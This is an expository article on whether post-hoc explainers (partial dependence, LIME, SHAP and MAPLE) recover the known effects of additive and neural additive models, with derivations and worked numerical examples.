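# Do post-hoc explainers recover the known effects of additive and neural models?

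## Additive models and the explainers tested on them

A post-hoc explainer is a method for finding out what role each input feature plays in a trained machine-learning model's predictions, without changing the model. If the model scores loan applicants, the features might be income, length of credit history and number of recent loans, and the explainer gives each one a number or a curve. Four explainers recur in this research: partial dependence, LIME, SHAP and MAPLE. They exist because the most accurate models on large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, as Lundberg and Lee observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

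One way to check an explainer is to run it on a model whose workings are already known, such as an additive model. An additive model's output is a sum of terms, each depending on one feature or a small group of features, so researchers can see directly what a feature added to a prediction and compare it with the explainer's number.

### Why an explanation is hard to check

Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. An opaque model also has a formula, but it may contain millions of parameters, and no part of it is labeled "the effect of income", so it cannot serve as a reference for checking explanations. Two explainers can give different values, signs or rankings for the same model and input, which researchers call disagreement, and nobody can tell which is right by inspecting the model.

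Checking whether an explanation reproduces the model's output is an obvious but weak test. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, give the counterexample of a linear explanation whose coefficients are all zero and whose constant equals the prediction. It reproduces that prediction exactly but gives no reason for it. They therefore score an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output at random points near the input, which rules out the empty explanation.

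An explanation that predicts the output well doesn't necessarily give the right reasons for it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that explanations with similar scores can contradict each other about the features. They compare this to judging a clustering algorithm without labels. A review they cite counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, and studies that tested the metrics found many of them unreliable.

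The model can also be a source of difficulty. Most explainers change or remove features and measure how the output changes, but they "remove" a feature by replacing it with something else, such as a zero or a random value. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that if training never included such inputs, the change in output partly reflects how the model extrapolates to them. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can succeed but that nothing in ordinary training guarantees it. Their company, Guide Labs, has an alternative to promote, a language model with built-in explanations, but the point about unfamiliar inputs holds regardless.

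### Faithful, plausible and true

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which means looking right to a person, and from truth about the world the data came from.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to religion and which no person would find a plausible sign of either topic. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could well have relied on it. The explanation was therefore probably faithful to the classifier, though implausible to a person, and it was useful because it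 exposed a bad dataset.

A model can also use a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps cancel noise in another feature. Suppose the target is a signal $s$, one feature measures $s$ plus some noise $n$, and a second feature measures only $n$. The second feature is the suppressor, and the best model subtracts it from the first. A faithful explanation must give the suppressor a contribution because the model computes with it, but someone who wants to know which features are informative about the target might call that contribution a mistake. An unused feature, one that does not appear in the model's formula, should get a contribution of zero even if it correlates strongly with the target.

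Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. The explanation's values must predict, within some tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. The second condition is strict, and the four explainers tested here were all designed for models not trained with explanation in mind.

### What counts as ground truth

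Researchers use "ground truth" to mean three different things. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) sorts the literature by meaning.

Some studies use human annotations as the ground truth. People mark the part of an image or the words in a text that should matter, and the experimenter measures how well the explanation overlaps with the marks. This tests plausibility, so if the model recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation scores lower because it highlights the water.

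In other studies, the experimenter builds a dataset in which only certain features determine the label, trains a model on it, and expects the explainer to pick out those features. This comes closer to testing the explainer against known effects, but the trained model is still opaque and can do well without using the features the designer intended. When the explainer misses a feature, the explainer may be wrong, or the model may never have used that feature.

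The third kind of ground truth is a readable model, often called a white box. It provides the strictest test of faithfulness because the experimenter knows the model's formula and doesn't have to assume that the model does what it should. These tests also vary in strictness. Some check only whether the explainer picks the features that the model uses, or ranks them in the right order. Others compare the explanation with a stand-in such as the model's gradient. Carmichael and Scheirer compare exact contributions, the amounts that add up to the prediction. A method that gets those right also gets the selection and ranking right.

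Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that rule-based classifiers, built in place of trained models, are suitable only for testing explainers that work from inputs and outputs, not those that look inside a learned model. This limit does not affect the four explainers here, which all work from inputs and outputs. The alternative Miró-Nicolau and colleagues propose is to keep a trained model and design data whose parts can be removed cleanly, as in an earlier dataset of synthetic birds with removable wings and beaks. The true importance of a part is then the drop in output when it is removed, $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_j)$. This measures the model directly, but it builds one definition of importance into the ground truth. If the output is the product of two parts that both equal 1, and a removed part counts as 0, then removing either one reduces the output to 0, and the two importances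 add up to twice the original output.

Trained additive models are readable but simpler than a typical neural network, so bad results on them are more informative than good ones. Carmichael and Scheirer reason that if an explainer does poorly on an additive model, there is no reason to expect better on an opaque one, and that good results show only that it can pass an easy test.

### Additive models

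Carmichael and Scheirer write an additive model as

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_m, \qquad \text{with } C_j = f_j(\mathbf{x}_{D_j}).$$

Each function $f_j$ is an effect, and $D_j$ is the set of features it takes as input. An effect is a main effect if $D_j$ contains one feature and an interaction if it contains several. A purely additive model has only main effects. The contribution $C_j$ is the value $f_j$ adds to the output for a particular input.

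One of their sample formulas has four features:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

Features $x_2$ and $x_3$ are unused. The terms $x_1$ and $e^{x_4}$ are main effects, and $x_4/x_1$ is an interaction. For positive inputs, $\log(x_1 x_4)$ equals $\log x_1 + \log x_4$, so what looks like an interaction is also the sum of two main effects. The same function can therefore have more than one list of "true" effects, even when its formula is known. Constants cause a milder version of this problem, because adding 5 to one effect and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged.

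The size of a contribution depends on the baseline it is measured from, which is often the average prediction. For example, if the effect is $x^2$ and its average over the data is 4, the contribution at $x = 3$ is 9 by the formula alone and 5 when measured from the average. The difference of 4 is the same for every input. A constant difference between an explained effect and the true one is called an offset, and it usually means only that the two are measured from different baselines.

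The slope is how fast the output changes as the feature changes near a particular input. For $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the slope is 6. An explainer that returns 6 and one that returns 5 may both be right about this model, because they may be measuring different quantities.

The best-known family of additive models comes from statistics. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, took ordinary linear regression, in which each feature enters as a coefficient times its value, and replaced those straight lines with smooth curves that the fitting procedure estimates from the data. With $K$ features, a generalized additive model (GAM) satisfies the equation

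$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y]\bigr) = \beta + \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i(x_i),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and each $f_i$ is a curve that averages zero over the data.

When the model predicts a quantity such as a house price, the link function $g$ usually leaves the sum unchanged, so the sum is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction is a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, but the sum can be any number. The model therefore treats the sum as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) and converts it to a probability. If $\beta$ is −2 and two features contribute 1.5 and 1, the sum is 0.5 and the probability is about 0.62.

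Converting log-odds to probabilities affects tests of explainers, because the model is additive in log-odds but not in probability. A contribution of 1 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.27 if the rest of the sum is −2, and from 0.50 to 0.73 if the rest is 0. If an explainer receives probabilities, the features therefore interact in the function it explains. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues set it up, explains a classifier's probability for a class, so anyone comparing its numbers with a GAM's curves has to check first that both are on the same scale.

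In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) kept the additive equation but made each $f_i$ a small neural network that takes a single feature as input. They trained the networks together and summed the outputs. One of their designs has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. Another has a single layer of 1,024 units of a special type that can learn sharp jumps, which ordinary units tend to smooth over. After training, Agarwal and colleagues shifted each curve so that it averaged zero over the training data, and added one constant to make up the difference.

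Plotting the output of each network against its feature shows exactly how such a model computes a prediction, because for any input one can look up the height on each curve and add the heights. How much accuracy is lost varies by dataset. On intensive-care records, a neural additive model predicted deaths about as well as an unrestricted network, with scores of 0.830 and 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On California house prices, its typical error was 0.562, compared with 0.492 for the unrestricted network. People might therefore use these models in practice, at least for tables of data.

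Carmichael and Scheirer extend the design for their tests by letting a small network take several features as input, so it is known which features interact. In the 8-billion-parameter language model of Madsen and colleagues, the score for each possible next word is the sum of contributions from named concepts and a reported remainder. The sum is exact, but the concepts are inside the network, and the layers that derive them from the input text are as opaque as in any other language model.

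### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence as a way to draw what a model does with one or two of its features. The procedure needs background data, a sample of inputs over which to average; Friedman used the training data. To find the partial dependence on income at a value of 40,000, one takes every row of the background data, overwrites its income with 40,000, leaves the other features alone, runs the model on all the altered rows and averages the predictions. Then one repeats this for other incomes. In symbols, for feature $j$ at value $v$ and $N$ rows of background data,

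$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(v, \mathbf{x}_{i,\setminus j}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for the features of row $i$ other than $j$. The result is a curve. For a single input, one reads the height of the curve at that input's value. No fitting takes place, and the only cost is a pass through the data for each point on the curve.

A partial dependence curve can hide interactions because it averages over the other features. Friedman modeled the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, and the model's output barely depended on gallium when zirconium was low, or on zirconium when gallium was low. Seeing this requires plotting both features together.

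Friedman also considered averaging only over rows whose actual income is near 40,000, but argued against it because the curve would mix the model's use of income with its use of correlated features. The same choice of which rows to average over came up again sixteen years later in SHAP.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues start from the idea that a complicated function can be nearly linear around a single input, so a linear model might describe it well enough there.

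The method first recodes the input as a list of ones and zeros that a person can understand. For a text, each position stands for a word, present or absent. LIME then makes many variants of the input by switching off random selections of the ones, and runs the model on each variant. It weights every variant by its closeness to the original, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighborhood. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the model's outputs by minimizing

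$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

in which $z'$ is the recoded form of variant $z$ and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated explanations. In the original version the penalty is a cap on the number of features, so the procedure selects a handful and then fits their coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation.

For tables of numbers, the standard software cuts each feature's range into bins, samples new rows, and records whether each new value falls in the same bin as the input's. The coefficient then compares being inside that bin with being outside it. With binning off, the regression uses the feature's value in standard deviations, and the coefficient is closer to a slope. A user can't interpret the coefficient without knowing which setting was used.

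The width of the neighborhood is also a choice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an early theoretical analysis of LIME, describes how a very large width makes every sample count, so that the linear model summarizes the function over its whole range, while a very small width limits it to the input's immediate surroundings. The coefficients also change from run to run because the samples are random, so *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) repeats LIME on the same input, typically 100 times, and reports the spread. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is strongly curved even close to the input.

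### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features of one input and the payoff is the model's prediction for that input.

The rule needs a value function $v(S)$, which stands for the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are available. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

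$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ if all of them arrive in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change that $i$ makes on arrival. With two features there are only two orders, and

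$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) restate for explainers in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Efficiency means that the values add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. The null player axiom means that a feature gets zero if it never changes $v$, whichever features are already present. Symmetry means that two features get equal values if they always change $v$ by equal amounts.

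The theorem determines the division for a given $v$, but not which $v$ to use. Different choices can give different attributions for the same model and prediction. For the model $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), each feature gets ½ if missing features take the value 0. If missing features take their values from the reference input (1, 0) instead, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1.

Most SHAP software uses many reference inputs in place of one, and there are two ways to do it:

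$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathbf{x}_S, \mathbf{X}_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathbf{X}) \mid \mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{x}_S\bigr].$$

Marginal SHAP fills in the missing features $\bar S$ from the background data without regard to the kept features. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the kept features. Suppose the model predicts house prices and the kept feature is a floor area of 300 square meters. Marginal SHAP draws the number of rooms from any house in the data, including one-room flats, while conditional SHAP draws it from houses of about that size. For a single kept feature, the marginal value function is the height of Friedman's partial dependence curve, while conditional SHAP uses the kind of averaging Friedman argued against.

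The two versions coincide when the features are independent, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes, but can differ when the features are correlated. Both use the average prediction as the baseline, so their attributions sum to the same total even when the individual attributions differ. The choice of version also affects which features count as null players, because the null player axiom is a condition on $v$, not on the model's formula. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a Shapley value of zero depends entirely on the value function.

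The name SHAP has covered both versions from the start. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, then assume independent features to make the computation manageable, which yields the marginal version. Later writers often take the marginal version as the definition. For example, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls it the most common value function and cites Lundberg and Lee for it. The R package SHAPR implements conditional SHAP by estimating how the features depend on one another, which can add error.

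Exact Shapley values require $v$ for every subset of features, which means $2^d$ subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets around this with a regression. It picks a number of subsets and, for each, fills in the missing features from the background data and averages the model's outputs. Then it fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature to those averages, giving a subset of size $|z|$ the weight

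$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}.$$

With four features, each subset of one or three features gets weight ¼, and each subset of two gets ⅛. The empty and full subsets would get infinite weight, so the software forces the fit to match them exactly, which ensures efficiency. The fitted coefficients are the SHAP values.

Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression with different settings. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression recovers the Shapley values when it is fitted over all subsets of features with Kernel SHAP's weights, squared error and no penalty. They also proved that LIME's usual settings do not recover them. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples only some of the subsets, so its values are estimates.

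### MAPLE

MAPLE (model agnostic supervised local explanations) also fits a linear model around one input, but it finds the neighborhood in another way. Plumb and colleagues begin by training a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to imitate the predictions of the model they want to explain. Each tree sorts the training rows into groups called leaves. A training row counts as close to the input $\mathbf{x}$ if it often lands in the same leaf. Its weight is

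$$w(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{c_k(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x})}{\mathrm{num}_k(\mathbf{x})},$$

where $K$ is the number of trees, $c_k$ is 1 if row $i$ shares a leaf with the input in tree $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{num}_k$ counts the training rows in that leaf. Two rows can be far apart in a feature that the model ignores and still be neighbors.

MAPLE next ranks the features by how much the first split of each tree improves the fit, and keeps the top few, choosing how many by accuracy on held-out data. It then runs a weighted linear regression on the training rows with those features and returns the coefficients. Unlike the other three explainers, it creates no artificial inputs, so the complaint about strange inputs does not apply to it. However, it can describe the model only where there are data, and it relies on a forest that is itself an approximation.

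Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that a coefficient of zero can mean either that the feature does nothing or that the model's output jumps at some threshold and is flat on the input's side of it. They suggest checking how the weighted neighbors are spread around the input, because a lopsided spread may indicate a nearby jump.

### Putting the outputs on one scale

Partial dependence and SHAP return values in the units of the model's output. LIME and MAPLE return coefficients. Plumb and colleagues describe MAPLE's coefficients as showing how the prediction changes if the input changes slightly, which makes them slopes. None of these outputs can be compared directly with an additive model's contributions.

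Carmichael and Scheirer convert the explainers' outputs into feature contributions. For SHAP, they add back the average of the true contributions, which removes the offset. For LIME, which they run on standardized features, they divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation to return to the original units. They then multiply the LIME and MAPLE coefficients by the feature's value. This multiplication is correct for a linear effect with no constant term, but it can fail for a curved effect even when the explainer finds the exact slope. For example, the slope of $x^2$ at 3 is 6, so multiplying by 3 gives 18, but the true contribution is 9.

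An error in such a comparison can therefore have three sources. The first is a difference of definition, as with the 18 and the 9, where the explainer correctly computes a different quantity from the one it is compared with. The second is estimation error, which shrinks with more samples or more background data. Any error that remains is real misattribution, in which credit goes to the wrong feature. Earlier tests did not always separate these sources. Carmichael and Scheirer found two that treated the coefficients of a linear regression as the true answer for SHAP, although SHAP does not return coefficients even when it works as designed.

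## What proofs show for purely additive models

For a purely additive model, algebra settles most of what an explainer returns, so a difference of definition can be found before anyone runs an experiment. Write the model as a constant plus one function per feature,

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

and let $\bar f_j$ stand for the average of $f_j$ over the background data. The results below hold on the scale on which the model is additive, which is the log-odds for a GAM that predicts a probability.

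The example throughout is $F = 2a + b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. At the input $a = 1$, $b = 2$, the output is 6, and the true contributions of $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 4. Over the data, $2a$ averages 0 and $b^2$ averages 1, because the average square of a feature with mean 0 is its variance. The average prediction is therefore 1, and the centered contributions (each contribution minus its average) are 2 and 3.

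### Partial dependence: the true curve plus a constant

Partial dependence on feature $j$ at value $v$ averages outputs that all contain the same term $f_j(v)$, while each of the other terms averages out to $\bar f_k$:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = f_j(v) + \Bigl(\beta + \sum_{k \neq j} \bar f_k\Bigr).$$

The part in parentheses, the offset of partial dependence, does not contain $v$, so it moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. In the example, the curve for $a$ has height 3 at $a = 1$, which is the true value of 2 plus the average of $b^2$, which is 1. The curve for $b$ has its true height of 4 at $b = 2$ because the average of $2a$ is 0.

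The two heights add up to 7, but the model's output is 6, because each curve includes the average effect of the other features. With $d$ features, the sum exceeds the output by $d-1$ times the average prediction. Subtracting each curve's average over the data removes this excess and leaves the centered contributions, 2 and 3.

The derivation uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which is true however the features are correlated. If $a$ and $b$ had a correlation of 0.9, partial dependence would still return 3 and 4. It would give the model some odd pairs, such as a high $a$ with a low $b$, but an additive model handles each value separately, and each value on its own does occur in the data. Madsen and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar inputs therefore matters little here. Estimation error from a small or unrepresentative background sample shifts the curve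 vertically but doesn't change its shape, so even one row is enough to recover the shape.

### Marginal SHAP: the contribution minus its average

The value function of marginal SHAP is just as easy to write out. Features in the set $S$ keep their values, and the others average out:

$$v(S) = \beta + \sum_{k \in S} f_k(x_k) + \sum_{k \notin S} \bar f_k.$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, the term $f_i(x_i)$ replaces $\bar f_i$ and nothing else changes. The change is the same whichever features are already present, so averaging over all orders of arrival has no effect, and

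$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \bar f_i.$$

In the example, $v$ is 1 with no features, 3 with $a$ alone, 4 with $b$ alone and 6 with both. Feature $a$ adds 2 whether it comes first or second, and $b$ adds 3. The values sum to 5, the prediction minus the average prediction. Correlation again makes no difference, for the same reason. The result for feature $i$ holds whenever $i$ enters the model through a term of its own, even if the other features interact with each other.

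Because the order in which features arrive doesn't matter, computing exact Shapley values takes only $d+1$ subsets, the empty one and one for each feature, instead of the $2^d$ in the general formula. The SHAP software library has a separate explainer for additive models, and its documentation warns that it gives incorrect answers if the model contains interactions. The documentation also notes that grouping correlated features, which restricts the order in which they arrive, has no effect on the explanations of additive models, as follows directly from the algebra.

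Additivity also makes Kernel SHAP's linear regression fit without error, because $v(S)$ is a constant plus one fixed amount for each feature present. Sampling only some of the subsets therefore adds no error, provided they are enough to determine the coefficients. The remaining estimation error is in the averages $\bar f_i$, and for a given background sample it shifts all of a feature's SHAP values by the same amount.

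Those averages depend on the reference. Sarpong and Commey list an input of all zeros, the average input and a sample of training inputs as common choices. In the example, the all-zeros input and the average input both have $b = 0$, so the effect $b^2$ is 0 and either reference gives 2 and 4. A sample of training inputs gives 2 and 3. For a curved effect, the average input and the average prediction are different baselines, and here the choice between them produces an offset of 1.

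### From Shapley values to additive models and back

The link between Shapley values and additive models is closer than this calculation suggests. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, consider any value function that meets two conditions. With all features present it must equal the model's output, and $v(S)$ may depend only on the values of the features in $S$. Marginal and conditional SHAP both qualify. They prove that every such value function splits the model into effects, with

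$$f_S(\mathbf{x}_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

The effect of a single feature is $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. The effect of a pair is $v(\{i,j\})$ minus the constant $v(\varnothing)$ and the two main effects, and larger sets follow the same pattern. All the effects add up to the model. With the marginal values from the example, the constant is 1, the effect of $a$ is $3 - 1 = 2$, the effect of $b$ is $4 - 1 = 3$, and the interaction is $6 - 3 - 4 + 1 = 0$.

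Conversely, any way of writing the model as a sum of effects $g_L$ defines a value function $v(S)$, the sum of the effects that involve only features in $S$. Applying the formula above to this $v$ returns the same effects, so choosing a value function is equivalent to choosing how to split the model into effects.

If the terms of the example are taken as written, $2a$ and $b^2$, the matching value function is 0 with no features, 2 with $a$, 4 with $b$ and 6 with both. Its Shapley values are 2 for $a$ and 4 for $b$. Whether the "true" contribution of $b$ is 3 or 4 therefore depends on where the formula puts its constants. Every split has a value function that matches it, so a claim that Shapley values recover the true effects is informative only if the value function was fixed beforehand.

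Bordt and von Luxburg prove that when marginal SHAP is applied to a purely additive model, its value function yields main effects and no interactions, and the Shapley values equal those main effects, however dependent the features are. Conditional SHAP has this guarantee only when the features are independent. The theorem extends to models with interactions if the explanation reports interactions of the same order, whereas ordinary Shapley values divide each interaction evenly among its features. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) show in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that partial dependence, Shapley and gradient-based explanations treat the non-additive parts of a model differently.

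Bordt and von Luxburg also checked whether the software's output agrees with the proof. They trained a GAM on US census data about commuting, ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings on the model's decision function, and plotted the values for one feature against the model's own curve. The points lay almost exactly on the curve. This is only one feature of one model, so it illustrates the theorem but does little to test it. However, the curve was a step function, which is flat almost everywhere, so an explainer that measured slopes would have returned zeros. SHAP returned the heights of the steps because its values depend on the input and the reference, not on what the curve does nearby.

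### LIME without bins: an average slope

LIME has no single closed form, because its settings change which quantity it estimates. The cleanest result covers a version without binning, in which the samples are normally distributed around the input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, fit an unpenalized linear model to such samples. They prove that with unlimited samples its coefficients equal the average gradient over the neighborhood:

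$$\text{coefficients} = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\bigl(\mathbf{z}, F(\mathbf{z})\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla F(\mathbf{z})\bigr], \qquad \mathbf{z} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{x}, \Sigma).$$

In a purely additive model, the slope in the direction of feature $j$ depends only on $x_j$, so LIME's coefficient for feature $j$ is the average of $f_j'$ around the input, and no other feature affects it. This also holds under LIME's usual weighting by closeness if the weight falls off as a bell curve, because normal samples with bell-curve weights behave like normal samples with a smaller spread.

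In the example, the slopes are 2 for $a$ and $2b = 4$ for $b$. Smoothing changes neither, since the slope of $b^2$ rises steadily and the excess on one side of the input cancels the shortfall on the other. But if the effect were $b^3$, the slope at 2 would be 12, and averaging over samples with standard deviation $s$ would give $12 + 3s^2$, or 15 for $s = 1$. For a curve that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, LIME's coefficient at a distance of 1 from the jump is about 0.24 for $s = 1$ and practically zero for $s = 0.1$, although an input above the threshold contributes 1 in both cases.

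Estimation error seems manageable in this version. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues compared the fitted coefficients with directly averaged gradients for small neural networks on one synthetic and two real datasets. About 100 samples were enough for the two to agree, far fewer than the paper's theoretical bound requires.

The place from which LIME draws its samples matters more. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, describe how the software, when it fits a plain linear approximation, draws samples from the data's overall distribution and then weights them by their distance from the input. The weighted samples no longer center on the input. If the samples for a feature have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the weights have width $\nu$, *Explaining the Explainer* gives the center as

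$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\nu^2 \mu + \sigma^2 x}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2},$$

a point between the data's mean and the input. Combined with the result on average gradients, this shows that LIME reports the slope at the wrong place. For $b = 2$ in the example, the center is $2/(1+\nu^2)$ and the coefficient is $4/(1+\nu^2)$. It comes to 3.2 for a width of 0.5, 2 for a width of 1, and 0.4 for a width of 3. The coefficient of $a$ stays at 2 throughout, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. So the kernel width alone decides which of the two features comes out on top, and more samples wouldn't help.

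### LIME with bins: a difference between averages

By default, the software does use bins, and its answer is then not a slope. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg, who also wrote the earlier analysis, study this default in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the data. To generate a sample, it picks one bin per feature with equal probability and draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. It does this independently for each feature, so the samples don't preserve correlations between features in the data.

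The weight of a sample depends on how many of its features fall into a different bin from the input's, not on its ordinary distance from the input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that, for the input (1, 1, 1), a sample at (1, 1, 10000) can get more weight than one at (1, 2, 2), because only one of its features falls outside the input's bin.

Garreau and von Luxburg derive the coefficients for any purely additive model. Let $m_{j,r}$ be the average of $f_j$ over samples in bin $r$, let $r^*$ be the input's bin, and let $p$ be the number of bins. Their formula simplifies to

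$$\text{coefficient}_j = m_{j,r^*} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{r \neq r^*} m_{j,r}.$$

This coefficient is the average effect in the input's bin minus the average effect in the other bins. The kernel width does not affect it, because it lowers the weight of every sample outside the input's bin by the same factor, which cancels in the average. A feature the model does not use has the same average effect in every bin, so its coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise.

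The simplified formula gives a coefficient that is in the units of the output and is close to a contribution. With four bins, the coefficient is 4/3 times the difference between the input's bin average and the overall average, so multiplying it by 3/4 gives the centered contribution averaged over the bin. Multiplying it by the feature's value, as one would a slope, makes no sense here.

Averaging over a bin can still lose a lot of information. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed and that LIME's samples follow the same distribution within each bin. The top quartile starts at 0.67, so $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ both fall into it. LIME's coefficients are 3.39 for $a$ and 1.14 for $b$, and multiplying by 3/4 gives 2.54 and 0.86. The centered contributions are 2 and 3. The ranking is reversed because $b^2$ is 4 at this input but averages only 1.86 over the bin. Any other input in the top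 quartile of both features, such as (0.7, 0.7), gets the same two coefficients. Narrower bins would reduce the loss.

Changing the number of bins can also remove a feature from the explanation. For a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, Garreau and von Luxburg explained an input near the middle of every range. With four bins, the coefficients were clearly nonzero. With five, the input fell into the central bin of every feature, the bins on either side balanced out, and all ten coefficients were close to zero. They regard this as a defect because the model uses those features, which is a fair complaint if the explanation is meant to give slopes. But a linear feature at its average value has a centered contribution of zero, and marginal SHAP would also return zero for it. For an input at the exact center, four bins therefore distort the contributions that five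 bins recover correctly.

Whether the width matters depends on how LIME measures closeness. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg had studied a variant that keeps the bins but weights samples by their actual distance from the input. For a linear model, each coefficient is still proportional to the model's slope for that feature, but the factor differs between features and depends on the width. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight unused features, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Under the default weights, this can't happen to a purely additive model because the width cancels out.

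### MAPLE: a partial derivation

MAPLE's coefficients come from a weighted regression, for which Plumb and colleagues give the formula

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W \mathbf{y}.$$

Here $Z$ holds the selected features of the training rows and a column of ones, $W$ holds the weights from the random forest, and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the model's predictions for those rows. If the model is linear, the regression fits perfectly and returns the exact slopes, regardless of the weights or how correlated the features are. This requires only that MAPLE has kept every feature the model uses and that the weighted rows vary enough to determine the fit. If MAPLE has dropped one of those features, the remaining features correlated with it absorb part of its effect.

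Curved effects are harder. For the coefficient of $a$ in the example, standard regression algebra gives

$$\hat\beta_a = 2 + \frac{\mathrm{cov}_w(r_a, b^2)}{\mathrm{var}_w(r_a)},$$

where $r_a$ is the part of $a$ that a straight line in $b$ cannot predict, and the subscript $w$ means that the forest's weights apply. The second term is real misattribution, because it credits $a$ with some of the curvature of $b^2$. It is zero if $a$ and $b$ are independent within the weighted neighborhood. Independence in the full data doesn't guarantee that. Each leaf of a tree is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and independent features stay independent inside one box, but MAPLE averages over many overlapping boxes, and the mixture can be correlated.

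When the second term is zero, the coefficient of $b$ is a slope averaged over the neighbors. If the neighbors are spread symmetrically around some value $m$, the coefficient equals $2m$. Plumb and colleagues found that the 20 most influential training rows for an input to a linear function were roughly centered on that input, except near the edge of the data. The value $b = 2$ is near the edge, with more rows below it than above. If the neighbors center on 1.8, MAPLE returns 3.6 instead of 4.

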